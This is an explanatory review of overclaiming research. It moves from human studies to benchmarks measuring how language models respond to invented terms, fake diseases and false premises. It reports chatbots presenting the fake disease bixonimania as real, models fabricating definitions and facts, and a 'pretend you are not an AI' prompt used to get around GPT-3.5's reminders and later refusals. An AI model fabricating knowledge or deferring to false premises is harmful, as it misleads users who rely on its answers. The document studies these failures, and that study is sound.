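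Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, report that true experts are less likely to overclaim, while people who see themselves as experts are more likely to. Real expertise protected people most when they also saw themselves as experts. Atir and colleagues add that experts judge what they know more automatically, which would leave less room for reasoning like "I know this subject, so I must know this term". Some people had taken the 2015 results as a warning about experts in general. The Psychologist, for example, wrote that experts have "a particular vulnerability" that puts them at risk of overclaiming.

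This agrees with Franzen and Mader's finding that overclaiming is associated with a lack of knowledge. It also shows why the link with IQ in Study 1 is a poor guide to how experts behave. A clever student may have heard a little about many things without knowing most of them deeply, which makes "plates of parallax" likely to seem familiar.

### The missing link with narcissism

The memory account would matter less if narcissists reliably overclaimed more than other people. Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, tested this with 704 adults from the general community, about five times as many people as in Study 1. They too compared people's self-descriptions with ratings by others and with a test of cognitive ability. Bias was unrelated to either discrepancy or to self-deceptive enhancement, though one version of the index had a modest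 link with narcissism. A sample that size would usually detect a correlation as small as .11, so it should have detected the coefficients of .22 to .30 from Study 1 if they held generally.

Ludeke and Makransky found a consistent and sometimes strong link with careless responding. This makes sense, because someone who ticks 4 for every item without reading gets a very high bias score, whatever he thinks of himself.

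Paulhus and colleagues could point out that they had checked for something similar by reversing the scale in one category. If many students had been ticking the same number throughout, the reversal should have changed the correlations. But that check involved 44 students, and community volunteers may well be less attentive. A more hopeful reply is that carelessness was hiding a real link between bias and self-enhancement. But when Ludeke and Makransky controlled statistically for careless responding, the links with self-enhancement barely got stronger.

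In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021) asked 168 people, mostly German students, to rate their familiarity with 13 real mathematical concepts and three invented ones: "saturated number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". About 64% claimed at least some familiarity with an invented concept, though only 7% had an average rating at or above the middle of the scale. The researchers also measured self-esteem and the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy.

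Narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy did not predict overclaiming. Together with self-esteem, they accounted for less than 1% of the differences in overclaiming between people, and the correlation with narcissism was .04 in magnitude. A link with Machiavellianism would have suggested strategic bluffing, and one with psychopathy would have suggested impulsive answers.

The study also tested whether overclaimers take more risks, since people who claim to know something false risk being found out. Participants rated their willingness to take risks, pumped up virtual balloons that might burst, bet money on a coin toss and decided how much money to trust to a stranger. None of these measures correlated significantly with overclaiming, and the largest correlation was .12. But people who felt surer that they could solve ten maths problems, such as working out a 30% discount, did claim more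 of the invented concepts (r = .30). This fits the findings on self-perceived expertise better than it fits narcissism. Keller and colleagues didn't test whether people could solve the problems, however, so we don't know how much of the confidence was misplaced.

This study is limited evidence on its own because it had only three foils, all from one subject, and a very short narcissism questionnaire. It also used the raw foil ratings without adjusting for claims about real items, which can make a correlation look weaker than it is. The sample of 168 is too small to rule out a true correlation with narcissism of up to about .2. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of narcissism was crude, but point to other research that used a finer one and still found no meaningful link.

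They also cite two larger investigations, which I include here with the rest:

| Source | Respondents | Link between narcissism and overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| Paulhus and colleagues, Study 1 | 137 | .35 |
| Study 2 | 239 | .26 |
| Study 3, honest condition | 76 | .21 |
| Study 4 | 157 | .19 |
| Ludeke and Makransky | 704 | modest, for one version of the index |
| Online study cited by Keller and colleagues | over 1,500 | .12 |
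| Four studies cited by Keller and colleagues | 1,300 in total | no meaningful correlation |
| Keller and colleagues | 168 | .04 in size |

The correlation between narcissism and overclaiming averages about .26 in the original studies, weighted by sample size, and is lower in all the later ones. Part of the difference may come from how Paulhus and colleagues built the questionnaire, since they kept foils that separated narcissists from other people. Some of those foils probably worked by chance in the early samples and failed in new ones. The first estimates in a line of research also tend to be too high, because small studies with weak results attract less attention. I think the most reasonable estimate for ordinary surveys is around .1, so narcissism would account for about 1% of the variance in overclaiming.

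### Overclaiming to get a job

Most of these studies gave people little reason to exaggerate. Job applicants do have one, and several researchers have tried to use foils to catch those who fake their answers.

Early results were mixed. According to the review in *Detecting Applicant Faking*, Bing and colleagues (2011) found that accounting for overclaiming helped a personality test predict students' success. Feeney and Goffin (2015) asked participants to imagine applying for a retail sales job, and compared an overclaiming questionnaire with how much each person's extraversion score rose from an honest test to the imagined application. The rise in extraversion was more closely related to how much faking participants later admitted than the questionnaire score was.

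But the comparison wasn't quite fair, because general knowledge, unlike extraversion, is mostly not useful in a shop, so an applicant who wants the job has little reason to pretend to recognise an obscure term. Dunlop and colleagues found that overclaiming indicated faking only when the items were relevant to the job, which supports this objection.

*Detecting Applicant Faking* repeated the comparison with more suitable items. It gave 123 people, none of them psychology students, a list of 36 real psychological terms and 12 invented ones, such as "visnophobia". They answered first honestly, then as if applying for a prestigious psychology scholarship they desperately wanted. The average bias index rose from −0.95 to +0.52, or nearly one and a half standard deviations. At the accuracy they showed, this is roughly equivalent to claiming to know 63% of the invented terms instead of 12%.

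People's accuracy in telling real terms from invented ones hardly changed (0.42 and 0.37), but they became much more likely to say they knew the terms. Those who overclaimed more also admitted to more faking afterwards (.43). Overclaiming tracked this admitted faking at least as well as the change in a motivation questionnaire did (.29).

This shows that motive can have a very large effect on the score, much larger than in Study 3, where the students knew about the foils and weren't asked to imagine applying for a scholarship. It doesn't show that motive explains claims made in the honest condition. The researchers told people to make themselves look suitable and always gave the honest version first, so participants could probably guess that their second set of answers should be higher. Real applicants might be more careful, because a false claim could lose them the job.

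Other results suggest that foils aren't a general test of dishonesty. Lee (2016), in the master's thesis *Honesty-Humility and the Overclaiming Technique*, simulated a selection process with students and online workers. Overclaiming was unrelated to Honesty-Humility, a trait that covers sincerity and modesty, even when participants had something to gain, although people low in the trait would be expected to have the fewest scruples about exaggerating. Watts and colleagues (2021) wrote an overclaiming questionnaire for sales jobs and found that its scores were unrelated to how well people later sold.

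### How much of the score comes from motive?

What overclaiming measures depends on whether we want to explain why some people claim more than others, or why the same person claims more on some occasions. Motive explains the variation between occasions well. People overclaim more when they want something and the items look relevant to getting it, and the scholarship experiment suggests that the increase can be large.

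It does badly on the first, at least in surveys where nothing is at stake. Even the correlation of .35 from Study 1 accounts for only about 12% of the variance in scores, or roughly 18% after correcting for unreliability in both questionnaires. With the same correction, the correlation of .12 from the larger online study accounts for about 2%. Since bias scores seem fairly stable from one month to the next, something else must account for most of the stable differences. Vague feelings of familiarity, different standards for saying yes and careless answering are all plausible causes, but nobody has measured them together in a way that would show how much each contributes.

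These percentages could be too low, because narcissism isn't the only possible motive. Someone may want to see herself as well read without being vain in general. Self-perceived expertise is the obvious place to look for such a motive, but the evidence there favours the view that people reason from what they believe they know, whether or not they believe it because they want to. An anonymous student's rating of 3 for "cholarine" probably reflects what feels familiar to her, and perhaps how much chemistry she thinks she knows. On the present evidence, it would be a mistake to conclude from her answer that she is trying to flatter herself.

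## Giving the questionnaire to a language model

Only one study so far seems to have given the OCQ to a language model. *Assessing the nature of large language models*, by Ann Speed of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2023. GPT-3.5 got two perfect scores. It is now several generations old, so those scores are a poor guide to current models, but anyone who repeats the test will face most of the same problems.

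### The Sandia study

Speed wanted to know whether GPT-3.5 had anything like a human personality. People's personalities change little in a few weeks, so she gave the model a set of tests on June 1, June 2, June 9 and July 10 and checked whether its answers stayed the same. She included the OCQ because she thought it might capture the model's tendency to hallucinate. After the perfect scores on consecutive days, she decided the OCQ wouldn't capture that tendency and dropped it.

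OpenAI's models kept reminding users that they were AIs without opinions or feelings, which made personality questions hard to ask. Speed therefore began with a request that included "I need you to pretend you are not an AI model". After GPT-3.5 agreed, she gave it roughly the instructions a human would get. Sandia didn't allow staff to use chatbots on its computers, so she typed each item into a personal iPad and recorded the answers on a different machine. The whole set of tests took over three hours.

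Her report gives "choraline" as an example of a foil, but the original spelling is "cholarine". This may just be a typo in the report. If she also typed "choraline" into the chat, the model was rating a foil that nobody had tested on people.

Speed reports only a perfect score, without separate rates for real items and foils. She presumably means that GPT-3.5 claimed the real items and rejected the foils. If she means only that it rejected the foils, a model that rated everything 0 would also have scored perfectly. On June 12, however, GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77% of the statements in a long clinical personality test, so it had no general tendency to answer no.

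The model's other scores are inconsistent. On the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, GPT-3.5 scored high on impression management and low on self-deception compared with human norms. This fits the view of Paulhus and colleagues that overclaiming goes with self-deceptive enhancement, not impression management. But GPT-3.5 also scored above the human average for narcissism whenever it used its ordinary persona, and on the same view narcissists should overclaim more.

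Speed suggests that the high impression management may come from OpenAI's efforts to keep the model safe. She later tested Samson, a chatbot based on a version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards. It scored 0 on impression management and very high on narcissism. Samson would have been an interesting model to test with the OCQ, but she had already abandoned that questionnaire.

### Whose knowledge was it reporting?

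When Speed asked GPT-3.5 what it was doing, it sometimes described a persona built from positive human traits. At other times, it said it was answering as it thought a human would. The two approaches could lead to quite different OCQ scores, because an admirable character might readily admit to not knowing a word, whereas a realistic one would make mistakes. The students in the 2003 study claimed to be familiar with a quarter of the foils, so a model that imitated one of them well would do the same, and we couldn't conclude from this that the model had an inflated view of itself.

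The students also claimed to know only 44% of the real items. If GPT-3.5 claimed to know them all, it was either role-playing someone with encyclopaedic knowledge or no longer role-playing when it answered this questionnaire.

On June 9, Speed asked the model for a persona with negative traits and repeated the personality tests. Its narcissism score fell from above the human average to well below it, while its Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores rose to just above average. An instruction about the persona could evidently change the results a great deal. She had dropped the OCQ a week earlier, so we don't know whether the new persona would have overclaimed.

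The instruction to pretend also stopped working. By July 28, GPT-3.5 had begun to refuse on ethical grounds, and a week later GPT-4 was refusing too. Two months after Speed began her study, no one could have repeated it by following her procedure exactly.

One alternative is to ask "Do you have any information about cholarine?", which a model can answer without pretending to be anyone. But psychologists haven't put that question to people, so comparing the answers with human scores would be risky.

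### Few foils and easy real items

Even a model answering as itself could get a perfect score without being very reliable. A model that claims none of 30 foils could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% (see the section on scoring). Giving it the same foils again doesn't provide as much evidence as testing it on 60 different ones. The real items are probably too easy as well, since nearly all of them appeared in the model's training data.

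*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a study of how models handle questions about invented things, uses a harder set of questions for some of its experiments. The set separates names that sound invented, such as "Karvistan", from more plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It also includes uncommon real facts, such as the capital of Nauru, to check whether a model that has become more cautious also starts refusing questions about real things.

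How hard a fake item is to reject depends on its category as well as the sound of its name. There are only about 200 countries, so a model can learn them all and reject Karvistan by elimination. There are far too many treaties or chemicals for that, so "cholarine" should be harder to reject than a fake country, at least for a model that wasn't trained on text about the OCQ.

### Had GPT-3.5 seen the answers?

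Data contamination occurs when test material ends up in a model's training data. The model can then do well by remembering the answers. *Natural language processing in the era of large language models* describes checking for this as nearly impossible with closed models, because outsiders can't inspect their training data. GPT-3.5 is a closed model.

Speed gave three reasons for not worrying much about this problem. The first was that many of her tests are hard to find. That may be true of the full list of 30 foils, but the 2003 paper by Paulhus and colleagues includes a sample page with a note naming its three foils. The paper is free from a university repository, so it could easily be in the training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet.

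Her second reason was that when she asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they had seen certain logic puzzles before, their answers were unrelated to whether they could solve the puzzles. This argument relies on the models' own reports of what is familiar to them, which is what the OCQ is supposed to test. A model that wrongly claims to know cholarine could also be wrong about which puzzles it has seen. Even if its reports were accurate, its exposure to the OCQ's foils might have differed from its exposure to the puzzles.

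She also argued that the model's answers varied a lot between sessions, which one wouldn't expect if it had memorised them. But both of its OCQ scores were perfect. If variation is evidence against memorisation, the lack of it here is a reason to be more suspicious of the OCQ results. The scores could equally mean that the questionnaire was easy, and we can't tell which explanation is right without access to the training data.

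Contamination could also raise a model's overclaiming score. A model that has seen "cholarine" listed among asteroids and photons, but not the note below the list, may treat it as a scientific term. Even a model that has read the note could truthfully rate the word above 0, since it has heard of cholarine as a fake OCQ item, but the OCQ would count that rating as an overclaim.

### How a foil stops being a foil

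Bixonimania, an invented skin condition, shows how quickly the status of a made-up name can change. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that she wanted to leave "breadcrumbs" showing how chatbots process data.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how obvious the hoax was. The team published two blog posts and the two fake studies, in which they thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise and credited funding from the Galactic Triad. At least one study contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some chatbots brought up the disease when people asked only about discoloured eyelids.

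Some of this may come from web searches rather than training. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer to April 13, while Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to April 26. If both dates are right, Copilot was relying on something earlier, perhaps the blog posts. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, so Copilot more likely found the posts through a web search than learned about them in training. This argument depends on Gadget Review's date, though, and Gadget Review isn't a strong source.

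When Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about the same symptoms in 2026, none mentioned bixonimania. When it asked directly whether the symptoms could be bixonimania, all three answered that the disease wasn't real. By then, the hoax had been in the news and had its own Wikipedia page. The chatbots may have improved at spotting fake diseases in general, or they may have had access to reports about this one. Researchers would now need a new foil to distinguish these explanations.

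For psychological tests of models, *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* recommends writing entirely new items, or checking the training data before reusing old ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of research on creativity, suggests using items written after the model's training data ends. It also warns that the data may contain the scoring rules. This matters for the OCQ because a model could recognise the format and infer that some items are fake, even if it had never seen those foils.

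Other teams need to see new foils to check the work, but once the foils are online, the next generation of models may learn them. One compromise is to publish some as examples and keep the rest private for later tests.

### What "familiar" means for a model

The OCQ's rating scale combines having come across something with knowing about it. People can sometimes separate the two. A student may remember a teacher mentioning hydroponics without remembering what it is. Speed points out that a language model's knowledge consists of facts, not memories of particular occasions. A model can't think back to when it heard a word, so "never heard of it" must mean something else for a model.

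*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* defines familiarity as the likelihood that related claims or entities appeared in a model's pretraining data. That data wasn't available to inspect, so the study used clues such as whether something appears widely in books and other media. On this definition, a model can be familiar with things that don't exist, such as Sherlock Holmes, because people have written so much about them. It wouldn't be familiar with a fictional detective that a researcher had just invented.

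The OCQ already follows the same principle. Its real items include well-known fictional characters, so a model that gives Sherlock Holmes a 6 hasn't overclaimed.

If a model's training data is public, a researcher could count how often a word appears in it and compare the count with the model's rating. But the rating may not reflect exposure. A model could give "ultra-lipid" a 3 because it can work out a meaning from "ultra" and "lipid", or because 3 is a plausible rating for a science term. A researcher can't tell from the rating alone which reason produced it.

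### Ratings, yes-or-no answers and descriptions

A yes-or-no question is easier to score than a rating, but it forces the model to choose even in doubtful cases. Two models that would both rate cholarine 1 might answer differently when asked "Have you heard of cholarine?", depending on whether they count a faint resemblance to a familiar word as a yes.

Asking for a description provides more information, because the model has to make specific claims, and these may show which real thing it has confused with the foil. But "Describe cholarine" presupposes that cholarine exists. Adding "if you recognise it" would reduce the pressure to answer.

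Models sometimes overclaim even when they are allowed to say that they don't know. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented species names and asked them to sort each into a "knowledge group". The instructions allowed "NA" for unknown species, but the models still assigned about a third of the names to a group. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 nano, 2.5% for GPT-5 and 92% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

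The OCQ's zero option therefore doesn't guarantee a perfect score, and the choice of model can greatly affect the score even when the format is the same. To measure the effect of format, researchers would need to have one model rate the same foils, answer yes-or-no questions about them and describe them, each in a separate conversation. No one seems to have published this comparison.

### Asking more than once

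Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model may rate a foil 0 in one conversation and 3 in the next. In Speed's study, GPT-3.5 solved between 9% and 45% of the puzzles in a word-association test, depending on the session. The species study collected 11,399 answers from 57 models on 200 names, or about one answer per name from each model. This is enough to compare the models' overall rates, but not to measure how consistently a model claims to know a particular name.

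A student who is asked the same question twice may remember her first answer, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations will not. Researchers can therefore give it the same questionnaire many times. Suppose two models both claim 10% of 30 foils on average over 20 runs. One claims the same three foils every time, perhaps because they resemble real words. The other claims each foil in two of the 20 runs. The first has trouble with particular words, while the second seems to have a generally loose standard for saying yes. A single run might not distinguish them. But 20 runs still involve only 30 foils, so it would be a mistake to analyse the 600 answers as if each were about a different foil.

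When many items are put in one conversation, the model's earlier answers stay in its context and may influence later ones. Asking about each item in a new conversation avoids this, but it also removes the rest of the list, including the real item "plate tectonics", which makes the nonexistent "plates of parallax" sound plausible. The test then differs somewhat from the one people took.

Small changes in wording also matter. Dagens' *Scientists invented fake disease—and AI told users it was real* reports that the same chatbot could treat bixonimania as real or fake depending on how someone phrased the question. A researcher who tries only one wording can't tell how much it affected the score. It would be better to write several versions in advance and report the false-alarm rate for each, since choosing one afterwards makes it easy to get the result the researcher hoped for.

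Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* adds that a chatbot's answers depend on what it finds online. If a model with web search looks up "cholarine", it may find the 2003 paper and correctly answer 0, although it would have claimed to know the word without searching. Psychologists would call this cheating in a student, but it can be normal behaviour for a chatbot, so researchers have to turn search off to measure what the model recognises without it.

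## How models respond to invented terms and entities

Researchers who study hallucination have tested language models on tens of thousands of foils. They usually ask an ordinary question about one foil, such as "What does X mean?", rather than request a familiarity rating, and count how often the model answers as if X were real. The resulting rate resembles a false-alarm rate and depends heavily on how the researchers made the foil and what they asked about it.

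### Scrambled species and imaginary bookshops

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on two kinds of foil in *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark developed mainly at Meta. They made the first kind by swapping words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, which produced species such as "Penapis lusitanica". They checked the results against the source databases, which hold more than 145,000 taxonomic records and about 250,000 drugs. This gave them 8,000 foils, 2,000 in each category.

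The second kind of foil consists of 1,950 businesses, events and products made up by language models, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Models often recognise that something they have just invented doesn't exist, so Bang and colleagues had two models propose names and a third combine them, and rotated the roles. They then searched the web to make sure that the names didn't turn up.

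All of the questions presuppose that the item exists, for example "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Another language model read each answer and judged whether the tested model seemed to believe in the item. Its verdicts matched those of human judges about 95% of the time. Bang and colleagues call the share of foils that a model treats as real its false acceptance rate. These are the rates for six of the models:

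| Model | Scrambled names | Invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% |

All 13 models accepted more of the scrambled names than of the other set, with averages of 58% and 24%. (One passage of the paper reverses this, but the paper's figures are clear.) The same model can therefore appear to overclaim a little or a lot depending on the foils. GPT-4o, for example, accepted two thirds of the scrambled names but less than a fifth of the other set.

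One possible reason is that a scientific name offers clues even when the species is invented. A Claude model described the nonexistent "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, and added, "That's about all the factual information I can confidently provide". Botanists have named several Mexican plants after the collector Townshend Brandegee, so this may have been an educated guess. A bookshop's name offers far fewer clues. It's also ordinary not to have heard of a particular bookshop, so a model may be more likely to say so.

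A model can have a low rate without recognising the foils. Models in the Gemma family refused to discuss real medicines as well as invented ones. The refusals on invented medicines counted in the models' favour, although they had nothing to do with whether the medicine existed.

### Foils missing from 2.3 trillion tokens of text

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made a much larger set of more than 60,000 foils, over half of them terms from medicine, science and law. They first joined pieces of real words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". They then replaced half of the words in a real term with other words, some real and some blended, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

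The rest are entities, meaning particular events, works and places. Jung and Gonen made these by attaching a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word or phrase from the same category. One result was "Battle for Wagner".

They then searched for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discarded any that appeared. This check is stricter than searching a single database. Because the process is automatic, researchers can also produce new foils once the old ones enter training data, which would have helped with bixonimania.

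An item can exist without appearing in Dolma, as Jung and Gonen acknowledge, and the collection only covers text up to 2023. A more awkward problem is that a phrase can make sense without being an established term. The obvious reading of one foil, "levamisole dermatitis", is a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. The benchmark would probably still count that explanation as a hallucination. "Cholarine" avoids this problem because it has no parts that add up to a meaning.

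Jung and Gonen asked two fluent English speakers to rate the plausibility of a sample of foils and some rare real items on a five-point scale. The invented terms averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.50, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The raters found the invented entities less specific than the real ones (2.64 against 3.62), which is easy to believe of names like "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". But the sample had only 50 terms and 60 entities, and the raters' agreement about the plausibility of terms was barely better than chance, so I think the ratings suggest little more than that the foils aren't absurd.

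### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

Jung and Gonen asked models whether each foil exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each answer was an abstention. Jung and Gonen define the hallucination rate as the share of answers that were not abstentions.

They tested six fairly small models on the full set. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

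| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 87% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% |

Every model treated more foils as real when the question was about meaning. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages, but without it the rate would still roughly double, from about 10% to about 23%.

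Some of the models that Jung and Gonen tested on smaller samples showed a much bigger gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate on invented terms rose from 2.83% to 35.00%. The rate for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 4% to 55% at the low reasoning setting. These models can evidently reject almost all of the invented terms, but they often don't when asked for a definition.

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such gap with entities. It treated 29.33% of them as real when asked whether they existed and 28.59% when asked about their meaning, so asking directly whether an item exists doesn't prevent overclaiming on every kind of foil. The reason is unclear, but the model may have treated a name like "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" as that of a small real event, or as a garbled version of one.

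A question about meaning presupposes that the item exists, which probably explains part of the gap but not all of it. "When was X first identified?" presupposes existence at least as strongly, yet the six models' average rate was only 22% for dates and 29% for places. For invented terms, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to fewer than 1% of the date questions, compared with 14% of the direct questions about existence, which don't presuppose that the term exists.

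Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place has to be specific, whereas many different answers could pass as a meaning. They also asked models about a term's etymology, its uses and its relation to other concepts, and the models fabricated more answers to these questions than to those about dates and places. This fits their suggestion, but it also fits the idea that models were working out an answer from the words in the foil, as with levamisole dermatitis, because a term's parts often hint at what it means but not at when someone coined it.

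The scoring may also contribute. Jung and Gonen classify an answer that a concept has no particular date as an abstention, even if the answer treats the concept as real. A model that treated every foil as real could therefore get a low hallucination rate on dates. This is less of a problem for questions about existence, because the model has to answer yes or no.

The existence questions included "Have you heard of the term X?", which is very close to what the OCQ asks people. Jung and Gonen report one combined rate for all the existence questions, so we don't know how often models said yes to this wording. Still, if models overclaimed to seem knowledgeable, these questions should have given them a good opportunity, but the questions mostly produced the fewest false claims. This is some evidence against self-enhancement and for models going along with the question, though it isn't decisive,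 because a model could also try to seem knowledgeable by giving a fluent definition.

### Bigger, slower and more specialised models

Larger models know more, but they don't always make fewer false claims about invented items. In HalluLens, the false acceptance rate for scrambled names rose from 20% for Llama 3.1 8B to 41% for the 70B version, then fell to 11% for the 405B version. When Jung and Gonen asked about the meaning of invented terms, a 70B Llama model also did worse than an 8B one, with a rate of 51% compared with 26%. The Qwen 3 models mostly improved up to 14B and then got worse at 32B. When asked where an invented event took place or where to find an invented work, the 14B model made something up 16% of the time and the 32B model 43%.

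The jump from 8B to 70B appears in two benchmarks with different foils, so it probably isn't specific to one test. However, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 67% of the scrambled names in HalluLens, far more than Llama 3.1 70B, which is the same size, so training may matter as much as size.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did badly on everything except existence questions. A 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 claimed that 9% of the invented terms existed but supplied a meaning for 67% of them. More thinking does not necessarily make a model worse at this. GPT-OSS 20B supplied meanings for 55% of the invented terms with a low thinking budget and 41% with a medium one.

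At the medium setting, the model hit its length limit before finishing about a fifth of these answers, and Jung and Gonen scored only the finished ones, which could skew the comparison. Even if it had fabricated a meaning in every unfinished answer, its rate would have been about 53%, slightly below the rate at the low setting. For questions about where a term came from, it finished only a quarter of its answers, so the apparent improvement (from 73% to 44%) could easily be due to which answers it finished.

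Jung and Gonen also compared three specialist models with general ones from the same families, using foils from the specialists' own fields:

| Specialist model | Field | Specialist's rate | General model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Medicine | 47.22% | 90.13% |
| BioMistral 7B | Medicine | 76.02% | 66.79% |
| SaulLM 7B | Law | 89.69% | 63.79% |

Real expertise seems to make people less likely to overclaim, but specialist training helped only one of these models. Fine-tuning on legal text might teach a model what legal definitions sound like without teaching it which terms exist. It might also weaken the general model's learned tendency to abstain. Jung and Gonen don't test either explanation, and three pairs of models are too few to establish what specialist training usually does.

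### Invented items and obscure real ones

A model can at best tell whether an item resembles its training data, not whether it exists. By that standard, a foil looks much like a real item that people rarely write about. Jung and Gonen tested this by asking the same questions about rare real items, which appear no more than 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times.

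Across 64 combinations of model, question type and item type, the abstention rate on foils correlated .755 with the rate on rare real items and only .322 with the rate on common ones. The 64 combinations come from just eight models, so they aren't independent and the correlations are less certain than they look. But the difference between the correlations is large, and the models also abstained in similar ways on foils and rare items, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

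Jung and Gonen conclude that foils can stand in for rare concepts in tests. This is useful for testing hallucination in medicine or law, where many real terms are obscure and checking every answer is laborious. But it complicates measuring overclaiming, because the OCQ's real items, such as photon and the Manhattan Project, are mostly common ones. A model that claims all of these and rejects the foil cholarine gets a high d′, but this doesn't show that it can tell real chemicals from invented ones. It might reject an obscure real chemical for the same reason.

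### False claims inside abstentions

The benchmarks count an abstention as a correct rejection. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions to see what else they contained. About 36% made specific factual claims about something related to the foil. Almost half of those, or 17.2% of all the abstentions (11 of 64), included claims that were wrong or about things that don't exist.

When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B answered that there didn't appear to be any well-documented event of that name. It then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta in 2017.

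With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. Hallucination rates are not necessarily too low by that amount, because these models did not claim to know the foil itself. Qwen passed on a strict reading of overclaiming, but its answer would hardly reassure someone who only wanted to know whether the model makes things up. The false-alarm rate is therefore a poor substitute for a general measure of hallucination.

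### What we know about the models of 2026

Most of these models are small, old or both. HalluLens came out in April 2025, and PhantomBench, though from 2026, tested no commercial model newer than Gemini 2.5. Nobody seems to have published comparable foil results for the leading models of 2026. The closest is probably the study of invented microbial species discussed above, which included GPT-5, a 2025 model. Unlike the questions in HalluLens and PhantomBench, its instructions gave models an explicit alternative to guessing.

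Several other tests do cover newer models, and they measure something related. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested whether they correct a user whose question contains a false premise. hugobowne, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's report, gives a success rate of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview and 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), the figure for Opus 4.7 is 77.2%. (Anthropic labelled its chart for Mythos Preview "Dishonesty rate", but this looks like a mistake, as *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest or does the system card* points out.)

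These models failed to object to a false premise between a fifth and a quarter of the time. We can't read this as a false-alarm rate, because a false premise needn't involve anything invented. Someone who asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity is mistaken about a real person and a real prize. A model that accepts the premise is deferring too much to the user or has its facts wrong, but it hasn't claimed to know something that doesn't exist.

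Anthropic's more recent reports don't list a false-premise test, so we can't follow these scores any further, but they do describe how the models handle factual questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates factual claims slightly more. It also reports a surprising number of cases where Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. This is roughly what we'd expect if the newer model had a lower threshold for answering. It would be risky to assume that newer models overclaim less just because they know more.

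Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes BullshitBench as 100 nonsense questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Unlike a foil test, which asks about invented items, the benchmark combines real terms in ways that make no sense. Three language models grade each response as a clear rejection, a partial rejection or an acceptance of the nonsense.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in PhantomBench, larger models didn't always do better, and several model families did worse with reasoning switched on. Arena speculates, plausibly, that training models to reason teaches them to solve whatever problem they are given, so they use the extra time to construct an answer instead of checking whether they should give one.

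How often a model is said to catch nonsense depends heavily on whether partial rejections count. petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the benchmark's code repository, lists May 2026 results for the chat version of GPT-5.5 with 34 clear rejections and 39 partial ones out of 100, which gives a rate of either 34% or 73%. A critique, also called *BullshitBench v2*, objects that the benchmark mixes up noticing nonsense with refusing to engage with it. A model that notices the problem, mentions it and then tries to help gets a lower score than one that refuses outright. The same question arises for foils. If a model says that it can't find "entermolecule chemistry" but that the term might refer to the chemistry of large molecules in the gut, it's debatable whether it has overclaimed.

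The company Artificial Analysis publishes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that includes a "hallucination rate". *GPT-5.5 Hallucination Rate* describes this as how often a model makes up a confident answer instead of declining when it doesn't know something. Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

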